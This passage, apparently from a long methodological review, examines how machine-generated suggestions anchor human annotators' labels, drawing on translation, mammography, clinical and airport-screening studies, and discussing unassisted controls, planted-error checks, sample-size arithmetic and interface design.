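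The experts also worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one participant who was interrupted. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for the change in agreement, but their test treats the 176 paragraphs per condition as independent observations. The paragraphs came from four people and four transcripts, so the result is much less certain than the p-value implies.

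The model's suggestions had influenced an earlier stage of the study, when the experts drew up the list of topics, and correcting tags later could not repair this. Two experts who worked without suggestions produced 27 topics, while two who started from the model's 22 ended up with 12, mostly by merging and deleting. After discussion, all four settled on 20 topics, 5 of which the model had missed. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended although it took up little of the text. If only the assisted pair had drawn up the list, annotators might have had no label for it.

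Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted this design to test a simple remedy. Six analysts assigned 13 topics to passages from Missouri school principals' improvement plans. They worked first without suggestions, then with suggestions from a language model, and finally with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be skeptical because of anchoring.

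| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Agreement with the model had risen by 19 points, and the warning reduced it by 2. The analysts also worked fastest after the warning, even though they had just been told to be careful. The warned condition always came last, so practice may explain their speed.

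Akter and colleagues also tested whether analysts used any of the 13 topics more or less often with suggestions. They found no significant differences and concluded that the analysts were not relying on the model too heavily. The result only weakly supports that conclusion. Unassisted analysts found the topic "academic assessments" in about 20% of passages, and only a change of about 13 percentage points or more would have been significant. Topic totals also stay the same when a label moves from one passage to another, so the clear rise in agreement with the model could occur without changing them.

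In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same annotators labeled one dataset of social media comments about the housing market without help and then corrected a language model's labels on another. They marked how concerned each writer was and what the writer thought was making housing more or less affordable. In the second round, annotators agreed much more with one another and used and combined the labels in different proportions. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, so it is unlikely that the second dataset simply contained different opinions. But everyone labeled without suggestions first, so some of the extra agreement may be due to experience with the guidelines.

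Machine suggestions can also widen the range of labels people use. Belcavello and colleagues' annotators chose among 1,429 "frames", the typical scenes that words call to mind, such as buying or moving. With suggestions, an average document contained 80.9 different frames, compared with 67.9 without them. Part of the increase came from more annotations per document, perhaps because the software drew attention to words that people would have skipped. Annotators accepted only 6.6% of the suggestions unchanged, and suggestions cut the average time per sentence by about two minutes, from 15 minutes.

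Even so, people's labels were closer to the machine's when they started from its suggestions. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the machine's labels scored 0.63 against labels people made from scratch and 0.78 against labels people made by correcting the machine's. Only one person annotated each sentence in each condition, so the study can't show whether suggestions made people disagree more or less with each other. Suggestions may help a project that needs many different labels but hurt one that needs independent opinions.

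### A video pilot that found no large shift

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo reach a more favorable conclusion from a pilot study of video labeling. Eighteen volunteers divided footage into segments and labeled each one "normal" or "abnormal". Each volunteer labeled five videos with machine-made segments already on the timeline and five without, and half started with the assisted videos. Suggestions cut the mean time per video by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 72% of the volunteers were faster with them. Gutiérrez and colleagues observed no large overall shift away from human consensus.

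The reason may be how Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) defined that consensus. Their fuller account, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, explains that six people labeled each video, three with suggestions and three without, and that the consensus pooled all six. They measured how well each person's work matched the consensus using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Assisted work scored 0.64 and unassisted work 0.63.

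If the suggestions had pulled the three assisted annotators' labels far from those of the three unassisted annotators, the pooled consensus would lie roughly midway between the two groups, and both would match it about equally well. Equal scores are therefore little evidence of whether a shift took place. A consensus built only from unassisted annotators' labels would be a better reference, provided that no annotator was scored against a consensus that included their own labels.

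Their results on other measures look more like those elsewhere. Annotators agreed with one another more with suggestions (0.67) than without (0.62). Assisted segments also formed tidier groups in 25 of the 30 videos, as measured by the same family of image-analysis models that had produced the suggestions. Gutiérrez and colleagues plausibly interpret this as less random variation in where people place the boundaries, but it would look the same if annotators had moved toward the machine's boundaries.

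The task probably also limited the suggestions' influence. The guide defined abnormal events as criminal, accidental or catastrophic, so annotators had less to interpret than with a label like "trust, rapport and relationships". They also had to watch each video in full before marking anything, and copy a suggested segment into their own timeline before using it. Sample size is a poor explanation, since Choi and colleagues saw a large effect with four people. A small shift in the video labels could easily have gone unnoticed, but the choice of measure is enough to explain why even a large shift might have been missed.

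### Keeping a random share of items unassisted

A project that uses suggestions can check for such shifts during labeling. The software withholds the suggestion on a small, random share of incoming items but still records it. The project can then compare the label distribution, agreement with the model, and disagreement among annotators between items with and without visible suggestions. Choosing the items by the model's confidence instead would make the two sets differ in difficulty.

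In a project with 10,000 items and one label for each, a 5% share gives 500 unassisted controls. If annotators choose the model's label on 60% of these and on 70% of the assisted items, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The real margin will be wider if a few people label most of the items, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other. Rare labels are harder to check. A label that people use on 2% of items would appear about ten times among the controls, which is enough to detect a jump to 9.5%, like the one for "basing decisions on data", but not a rise to 3%.

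The time that unassisted controls add depends on how much time the suggestions save. At the speeds in the video pilot, labeling all 10,000 items with suggestions would take about 407 hours, and withholding suggestions on 500 of them would add 6 hours, or 1.5%. At the speeds Choi and colleagues measured, withholding them on the same share would add almost 7%. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions saved no time, so controls would have added none. Measuring disagreement takes longer because two people have to label the same item. In the video example, a second label on the 500 controls and on 500 assisted items would bring the total extra time to about 53 hours, or 13%.

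The controls also give the project a fairer test set for the model, because the model's suggestions have not directly influenced their labels, and they can help to correct the totals. Errors in a model's labels may correlate with the variables a researcher is studying and so lead to false conclusions, according to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025). One simple correction takes the model's rate for a label over all items, then adds the difference on the controls (people's rate minus the model's). For "basing decisions on data", the model's rate is 9% and people's is 7 points lower, which gives 2%. This correction assumes that the project wants to estimate how people would label the items unassisted.

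If the same people label everything, habits from the suggestions may carry over to the unassisted items, as may have happened with Schulz and colleagues' medical experts. If so, the comparison will underestimate the shift. A large project could guard against this by also choosing a few annotators at random and never showing them suggestions.

### Whether the new labels are better

Researchers who find a shift still have to decide whether it is a problem. A crowdworker faced with 20 possible labels may forget some of them, and a suggestion can be a reminder. In that case, people converge because they notice things in the text that they had overlooked. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) hypothesizes that annotators disagree because texts and codebooks are ambiguous, and predicts that a clearer codebook would increase agreement. It also predicts that crowdworkers,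 who have less reason to pay attention, will agree with other human coders less than language models do. If so, Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted crowd is a poor standard. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further and identify conditions under which a language model estimates a group's collective view better than human annotators can, along with limits beyond which human judgment remains essential.

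Schroeder and colleagues used two models, which offers one way to test this reply. If suggestions mainly help people notice what is in the text, the crowd that saw GPT-4's tags and the crowd that saw Llama's should have produced similar labels. If people mainly follow whatever they see, each crowd's labels should match the tags it saw much better than the other model's tags. On average, each crowd matched its own model at 0.79, and the models matched each other at 0.62. These scores fit both explanations, because a single set of labels could match both models at 0.79. Scoring each crowd's labels against the other crowd's model would help separate the explanations and would require no new annotation.

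The people who wrote the codebook could settle what it was supposed to mean. In New York, the community workers had also labeled excerpts from the conversations themselves. They could review the excerpts where the assisted and unassisted majorities differ, such as the additional ones for "basing decisions on data", and pick the better label without knowing which group chose it. If they usually preferred the assisted label, the shift would count as an improvement for anyone who wants the codebook applied as its writers intended.

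That test would not help a project that wants to record how different people read a text, because the disagreement is part of its result. Such a project needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. To find out, it could ask unassisted annotators to label the same items again some weeks later. Annotators who were careless the first time will often change their answers, while those who see the matter differently from others will mostly repeat theirs. Suggestions are removing noise if they reduce only the disagreements that vanish on the second attempt. If they also reduce the ones that people repeat, annotators are giving up views they would otherwise have kept.

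## Planting wrong suggestions to measure anchoring

Unassisted controls show how much suggestions shift the labels overall, but little about the effect of wrong suggestions when those are rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, 500 random controls will include only about 25 items that it got wrong. A project that needs more can plant wrong suggestions, and it has to know the correct answers only for the items where it does so. On subjective tasks, this works only with suggestions that no careful reader could defend.

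### Preparing the planted errors

In an invented example, a model marks drug names in clinical notes and nurses review the marks. The project team first compares the model's output with gold labels on a few hundred notes and finds that 60% of the errors are missed drugs, 30% are marks on words that aren't drugs, and 10% are marks with the wrong boundaries. The planted errors should resemble these, and the easiest way to do that is to copy real ones, such as a mark on a lab test whose abbreviation looks like a drug name.

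The mix matters because reviewers catch some types of error much more often than others, as Beck and colleagues found with emissions figures. A project can plant equal numbers of each type and weight the results afterward:

expected undercorrection = sum over types of (share of real errors × share of planted errors let stand)

If the nurses fail to correct 40% of the missed drugs, 10% of the false marks and 20% of the wrong boundaries, the expected rate for the model's real errors is 29%. A plain average of the three rates would give 23%.

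Someone also has to check that the planted errors are actually wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a crossover study of people labeling medical images with and without AI, half of the apparent over-reliance came from ambiguous images and faulty labels. Judged by the images' original labels, participants followed a wrong AI output in 15.6% of assisted trials. Leaving out 23 ambiguous images reduced the figure to 11.4%, and correcting the labels of the other 27 against an independent radiologist standard reduced it to 7.8%.

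Next, the project decides how often to plant errors. If the model errs on 5% of items and the project plants errors on another 2%, the suggestions look only slightly worse to reviewers than usual. Planting errors on 30% of items gives results sooner, but reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start to check more carefully, and people are also better at spotting things that appear often. The measured undercorrection would then be lower than in everyday work. The planted errors should be placed at random and in different positions for each reviewer, so that nobody can learn a pattern or warn a colleague.

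Each item with a planted error also needs an unassisted version. Half the nurses see the note with the wrong suggestion and half see it with none, and the groups swap on the next planted item. The effect of the suggestions is the difference between the error rates with and without them.

Scoring should separate reviewers who fix the error from those who replace it with another wrong answer. It should also count how often reviewers change correct suggestions, because a reviewer who rejects every suggestion would catch all the planted errors. The planted errors must also be removed from the data. Otherwise, if reviewers accept 20% of 250 planted errors, 50 wrong labels will end up in the finished dataset. The safest procedure is to tag each planted error in a hidden field, restore the machine's original suggestion, and give the item to someone who hasn't seen it.

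Annotation software can handle part of this. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a translation evaluation platform that can show machine-made error marks and insert items with known answers. It records whether the annotator passes these checks but doesn't tell them the result. Tutorial items use the same mechanism but display a warning and don't let the annotator continue until the answer is right.

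### False suggestions and omissions

A reviewer can catch and reject a false suggestion by examining the label shown, but can catch a deliberate omission only by searching the whole item.

Planted false marks and planted omissions also need different baselines. Few people working alone would mark a random harmless word as a drug, so nearly every false mark that reviewers accept is due to the suggestion. But people often overlook real drug names on their own, so distinguishing reliance on the machine from ordinary oversight requires a comparison with unassisted annotations.

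In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both kinds of error, using a commercial AI system's real mistakes instead of invented ones. Ten readers from the British breast screening program judged 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the AI's prompts. The researchers chose the cases to include 14 cancers the AI missed and 14 normal mammograms it wrongly flagged. With the prompts, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% on the missed cancers. Their specificity (the share of normal mammograms they correctly judged normal) rose from 21% to 39% on the wrongly flagged ones.

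A false prompt therefore seemed to help. The AI gave each prompt a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three prompts scoring between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. False prompts still added reading time. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, though the prompts included correct ones.

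Readers may also have become less willing to call women back for further tests in the second round. That would explain both results, because they would miss more cancers and clear more normal cases whatever the AI had marked. The design doesn't rule this out, since all ten readers worked without the AI first. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI did flag would help to settle the question, because a general reluctance should have lowered that sensitivity too.

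In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, all the over-reliance that remained after the label corrections came from people agreeing with the AI that nothing was wrong when something was. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the corrections added findings that the original labels had missed. Some of the AI's supposed false alarms therefore probably became correct detections, leaving fewer false alarms for anyone to accept.

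### Omissions in translation ratings

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) planted omissions while testing a faster way to rate translations. Native German-speaking professional translators marked the errors in English-to-German translations and scored each one from 0 to 100. In the assisted condition, a program based on GPT-4 had already highlighted likely errors, and the translators could remove, change or add highlights.

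For every 100 segments, each about a sentence long, the researchers added 12 checks. In each check, they replaced part of a translation with nonsense and made sure that the AI did not highlight it. In their illustration, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" becomes "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI correctly highlights "he", which should be "they", but does not highlight the nonsense. Each translator also rated the intact version at another point, so the researchers could compare the two ratings.

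| | Without AI highlights | With AI highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Translator marked the damaged phrase | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version got more error marks than the intact one | 54% | 61% |
| Damaged version got the lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Average score, damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| Average score, intact version | 79.5 | 75.8 |

With the AI's highlights, translators marked the damage more often but were less likely to give the damaged version the lower score. The last two rows show that the damaged versions scored the same on average in both conditions, while the intact versions scored about four points lower with highlights. The highlights probably narrowed the gap by making the intact translations look worse, not by causing translators to overlook more damage. The unassisted translators must also have noticed more than they marked, since they scored the damaged version lower far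 more often than they marked the damaged phrase.

AI assistance reduced the time per segment from 58 to 52 seconds, or about 10%. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize a larger saving, from 71 to 31 seconds per marked error, but most of this comes from the larger number of marks. Assisted translators ended up with 1.63 marked errors per segment, most of them supplied by the AI, compared with 0.45 for translators working alone. A project that pays for finished segments would save about 10%.

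Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. Their checks support this for glaring omissions, but not for subtler ones or for segments where the AI highlighted nothing. Translators added no marks to 88% of the segments without highlights, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the AI misses few errors. Translators who trusted the absence of highlights would have produced the same figure. Counting the errors that unassisted translators marked on the same segments would help distinguish these explanations.

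The researchers also planted no false highlights, although they had set up the AI to highlight too much rather than too little. The AI produced more than three times as many highlights as translators working alone, and some of the extra ones were presumably wrong.

### False error marks among professional raters

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested how professional translators react to false error marks. The translators reviewed existing marks on Chinese-to-English and English-to-German news translations without being told whether a person or a machine had made the marks. In one document per language pair, the researchers added a false mark to every segment of every system's translation. For each false mark, they randomly picked one or two words that none of three earlier raters had marked and labeled them as a major error of a random type. To hide the false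 marks, they mixed them with genuine marks from the rater who had found the most errors in that document.

On average, raters left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. They deleted most of the others and changed 4 to 5%, for example by altering the type or severity. Riley and colleagues had expected hardly anyone to keep the false marks. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few raters kept far more than the rest, including one English–German rater who kept 78.8%.

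For comparison, raters who reviewed a colleague's genuine marks kept 61.9% of them in Chinese–English and 67.3% in English–German. Most raters could clearly tell false marks from genuine ones, but the rater who kept 78.8% of the false marks apparently couldn't, or didn't try. A team-wide average would have hidden this difference.

No unassisted group annotated these items, but the design makes one less necessary because three people had already read the same words and left them unmarked. The baseline isn't quite zero, since first readings miss many errors. Reviewers of a colleague's work added more than 50 new marks for every 100 existing ones, so a few of the randomly chosen words may have been real mistakes. The researchers used the "major" label to make that less likely.

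Starting from a machine's marks saved these raters 12% of their time in Chinese–English and 2% in English–German, a small gain, as in the other translation study. Riley and colleagues found that raters agreed more closely with carefully reviewed human annotations when they started from the machine's marks, which is a reason to use the marks even if they save little time.

### Planted errors in medical trials

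Medical research has produced some of the largest estimates of how much wrong advice can affect people's judgments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each screen showed a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

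| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never read these mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns is the gain from right suggestions plus the damage from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced readers would have been correct on 60% of the cases by themselves, 20 points of their 60-point gap would be gain and 40 would be damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and wrong on an artificially large share of cases, so the figures don't apply directly to clinical practice.

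*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other group could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

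If those scores average all six cases, the loss on each case with flawed advice was probably much larger. It would average 28 points if the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice would be around 40 points. But the trial had no group without advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations, so this estimate, like the one for mammography, combines the harm of flawed advice with the missed benefit of correct advice.

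AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with advice plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, with at least a month between readings. Without telling the readers, the researchers had moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one step, which made the errors plausible. Readers followed the advice on 36.1% of the altered cases when it came first, and changed a correct answer to match it on 33.9% when it came after their own reading.

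A baseline matters more for plausible errors than for absurd ones, because some radiologists would choose a neighboring category even without the suggestion. The unaided readings can be used to find how often these readers did. With heatmaps, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. That is a large improvement, but everyone saw the heatmaps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice.

Trials can also underestimate the harm if they score the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw deliberately misleading estimates of cancer risk. Their BI-RADS categories did not get significantly worse, but their management choices became significantly less accurate overall. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A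 labeling project that collects both detailed marks and an overall score should therefore test both, since the translators' marks and scores moved in opposite directions.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) isolates the effect of a false label without an unassisted group. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had supposedly classified as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each outcome immediately. The groups differed only in their label, so any difference in treatment had to come from it.

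The physicians treated the groups differently and mostly didn't learn from the outcomes that the classification was wrong. In the second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and they didn't realize that either. Someone who gives the drug less often to "lowly sensitive" patients sees fewer of them recover, which seems to confirm the label. Annotators usually get no feedback, so a project can't rely on them to notice that a type of suggestion is unreliable.

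### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers accept a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If reviewers accept 20% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 246 planted errors. Even if reviewers catch all 50, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 6%.

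The effect of the suggestion is a difference between two rates, which is harder to estimate than a single rate. Suppose 20% of reviewers accept a wrong suggestion and 5% give the same wrong answer unaided. The 15-point effect then has a margin of error of nearly 13 points with 50 judgments in each condition, and about 6 points with 246 in each. At the translation raters' speeds, 246 assisted and 246 unassisted judgments would take about seven and a half hours of paid work, which would produce usable labels only if the unassisted judgments go into the dataset.

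These formulas assume that every judgment is independent, but several judgments by the same person are not. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of judgments by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of planted errors per rater, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one rater's results are to each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose ρ is 0.1, a modest value given how far apart Riley and colleagues' raters were. If ten raters share 246 planted errors, the design effect is about 3.4, so the judgments contain as much information as 73 independent ones, and the margin grows from 5 points to 9. If 50 raters share the same errors, the margin is only about 6 points.

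Planting more errors soon stops helping. With ten raters and ρ at 0.1, even an unlimited number of planted errors gives no more information than 100 independent judgments, so the margin can't fall below about 8 points. A margin of 5 points requires at least 25 raters. These limits apply when the goal is to predict how other annotators would behave. A manager who only wants to know how often these ten people accept errors can use the simple formula.

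If 30 reviewers all see the same eight planted errors, their 240 judgments depend heavily on whether those eight happened to be easy to spot. The false marks in *MQM Re-Annotation* all came from one document per language pair, so some of the difference between 12.8% and 24.8% may come from the documents.

### Errors that are too easy to spot

Airports planted errors to test security staff long before anyone reviewed a language model's output. *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (Route Fifty, June 2000) described a new US Federal Aviation Administration system that inserted images of guns and other weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and recorded how staff responded. This method, called threat image projection, measures vigilance rather than anchoring, because the screeners see no machine suggestion. But a projected gun is similar to an omission in pre-annotation, since nothing on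 the screen points to it.

The practice has since produced far more data than any annotation experiment. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fictional threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. When a screener reported a threat, a message immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, the system removed it from the image and the screener inspected the bag again, so no real weapon could pass unexamined because of the test.

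A common worry is that planted errors measure only how well people find planted errors. Buser and colleagues checked this against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who detected more projected images also did better in the covert tests, but the average detection rate there was lower, at 79%. Planted errors can therefore be good for comparing people or periods and still overstate everyone's reliability.

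Part of the reason is that many of the images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They judged that 34% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that passed through another object, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to look for the flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

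The squirrels in the translation experiment have the same weakness. Planted nonsense can identify someone who isn't reading, but a reviewer who catches all of it may still miss a wrong tense that the AI left unmarked. Before using planted errors, a project could mix them with the model's real ones and ask a few colleagues to pick out the fakes. If they do much better than chance, the planted errors need more work. Afterward, the project can compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for any real errors that an expert review finds.

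Planted errors also become less useful over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test became worse at distinguishing between them. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images once the average detection rate nears 90%.

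### Lost trust and honest dealing

Planting wrong suggestions can change how people treat the right ones. Zouhar and colleagues' translators accepted 84% of the AI's highlights in the document just before a check and 73% in the one just after it. The highlights had presumably not become worse, so some of the extra rejections were probably overcorrection. If one planted error makes people more suspicious, they may also be more likely to catch the next, which would make the measured undercorrection too low.

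It isn't clear how long such an effect lasts. Beck and colleagues varied the accuracy of the suggestions on annotators' first three screens and saw no influence on the next seven. A project can test for the effect by giving some annotators no planted errors and comparing how often the two groups accept ordinary suggestions. If the difference is large, the project should plant errors in short, occasional rounds rather than throughout the work.

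Planting errors also means misleading people. The radiologists in the studies by Dratsch and Pesapane did not know that researchers had chosen the wrong suggestions, and telling them would probably have made them more careful. Annotators whose pay or reputation depends on their output have more reason to object, because they spend time on items that the project will throw away and may lose work over planted errors. Airport screeners know about the projected images, and the results still predict how they do in covert tests. So a project that plans to keep planting errors indefinitely can tell its annotators in advance, since any extra care they take will be part of their normal work. A project that measures anchoring only once can ask for consent to undisclosed quality checks, pay for every planted item, and explain the planted items afterward.

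Penalizing individuals takes much more data than measuring a team. The platform that Zouhar and Kocmi describe can give crowdworkers an "accept" or "reject" code depending on how many checks they pass. If passing requires 10 out of 12, someone who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run would fail 44% of the time by chance, and someone who catches 60% would pass 8% of the time.

Buser and colleagues measured the same problem with a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. About 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images depending on the period. Reaching 0.9 took 357 to 728. Few annotators will see that many planted errors, so a low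 score is a better reason to look at someone's work than to withhold their pay.

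## Accepting or rejecting a suggestion compared with labeling from scratch

Planted errors can be used to measure how many wrong suggestions reviewers leave uncorrected, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that on many screens, accepting a suggestion takes less work than correcting it. The table shows what an annotator has to do to record an emissions figure from a company report on each of four kinds of screen.

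| Screen | Work if the suggestion is right | Work if the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Check the report, click | Check the report, click |
| Yes or a typed correction | Check the report, click | Check the report, click, type the right value |
| Prefilled box | Check the report | Check the report, delete the value, type the right one |
| Empty box, no suggestion | Find the value, type it | Find the value, type it |

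Annotators have to look at the report only when the label box starts empty. On the other screens, they can finish without checking anything, and if the box is prefilled, they don't have to do anything.

Accepting and rejecting a suggestion take equal effort on a yes-or-no screen, but if the annotator rejects it, someone has to label the item later.

### How extra effort shifts the decision

Reviewers are often unsure even after checking. Let *q* be the probability, in the reviewer's view, that the suggestion is wrong. Let *M* be what it costs the reviewer to let a wrong suggestion stand, *F* what it costs to reject a right one, and *e* the extra effort of rejecting. Rejecting is worthwhile if *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F* + *e*, which means

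*q* > (*F* + *e*) / (*M* + *F*)

In an invented example, a reviewer considers accepting a wrong suggestion or rejecting a right one as bad as 10 seconds of extra work. If rejecting takes no more effort than accepting, the reviewer should reject any suggestion that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes 4 seconds longer, the reviewer should reject only when at least 70% sure the suggestion is wrong. If the reviewer cared half as much about mistakes, that threshold would rise to 90%.

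Reviewers with a higher threshold for rejecting suggestions accept more wrong ones but also reject fewer right ones, so overall accuracy can go up or down.

Survey researchers know well that when respondents notice that one answer brings follow-up questions, some start giving the other. Based on this research, Beck and colleagues predicted that annotators would correct fewer suggestions if each correction required more work.

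### A randomized test of the typed correction

The experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, randomly varied three features of the task among 2,784 workers. Half had to type the right value after ticking "incorrect". Half saw only right suggestions on the first three tables, while the others saw only wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

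Everyone saw the same ten tables, and only the last seven counted toward the scores. The researchers wrote all the suggestions themselves and modeled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made with similar tables.

Workers who had to type a value made fewer corrections than workers who only had to tick a box. They let more wrong suggestions stand and rejected fewer right ones, as expected from the threshold. Their accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66%, and a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics and time on the task showed no difference.

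Three of the seven scored suggestions were right and four were wrong, so the change in accuracy was

(3 × fall in overcorrection − 4 × rise in undercorrection) / 7

For accuracy to stay the same, the drop in overcorrection had to be a third larger than the rise in undercorrection. If the machine were right on 90% of items, the same two changes would raise accuracy, because there would be nine right suggestions for every wrong one.

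A single table may explain much of the fall in overcorrection. The suggested figure for BlackBerry was right, but recognizing this required knowing the difference between two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled the table correctly. Anyone who accepted the figure to avoid typing would have scored higher without understanding the table any better.

Even if two screens produce equally accurate labels, the one on which reviewers accept fewer wrong suggestions may be preferable. A second person can check the rejected suggestions and restore the correct ones, but nobody rechecks the accepted ones. Where the effort of making corrections could affect reviewers' judgments, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones.

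If the first group of reviewers rejects 200 of 1,000 suggestions, a second group has to read the tables for those 200 too. The second group could enter each value in an empty box, without seeing the machine's value. If they enter the same value as the machine, the first reviewer was probably wrong to reject it.

The other two features, early errors and the bonus, had no meaningful effect. Early errors may have made no difference because workers judged each table afresh, or because they already had firm beliefs about AI. The bonus was a weak test of incentives because only one worker in ten won it, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, or 4% of the basic pay. The difficulty of the tables may also have limited accuracy more than low motivation did.

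### Skeptical reviewers and hard errors

Beck and colleagues also surveyed attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of the respondents went on to complete it. Skeptical respondents rejected more suggestions, including some correct ones, but they accepted fewer wrong ones and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did.

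The skeptics' advantage may depend on how often the suggestions were wrong. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected them all would have been 57% accurate and one who accepted them all 43% accurate. The experiment therefore rewarded a general tendency to reject. Suppose a skeptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones. In this experiment, the skeptic would be slightly more accurate, at 70% against 69%. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the enthusiast would be more accurate, at 78% against 70%. Beck and colleagues sensibly recommend a varied group of annotators instead of a team of skeptics.

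The type of error made a much bigger difference than any of the three features. Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, both of which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule, such as the rule that a figure has to cover the whole company. In those cases, the suggested number could match the table and still be wrong.

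The experiment had no unassisted control, so it can't show whether an empty box would have made workers think harder about the rules, or whether any of these screens gives better data than labeling from scratch.

### Prefilled marks in clinical notes

The emissions workers judged one value per screen, so their results don't show whether reviewers overlook what the machine left unmarked. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021). Their 18 participants, who were senior medical students and recent graduates, marked medical terms in hospital notes and linked each term to one of more than 400,000 concepts in a vocabulary. For example, the shorthand "carbo" might stand for the cancer drug carboplatin.

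In the second stage of the study, most of the clinicians received notes in which software had already marked and linked about three-quarters of the terms. They could accept a suggestion with one click, change its label or delete it. About 15% of the suggested labels were wrong. Three clinicians worked without these suggestions.

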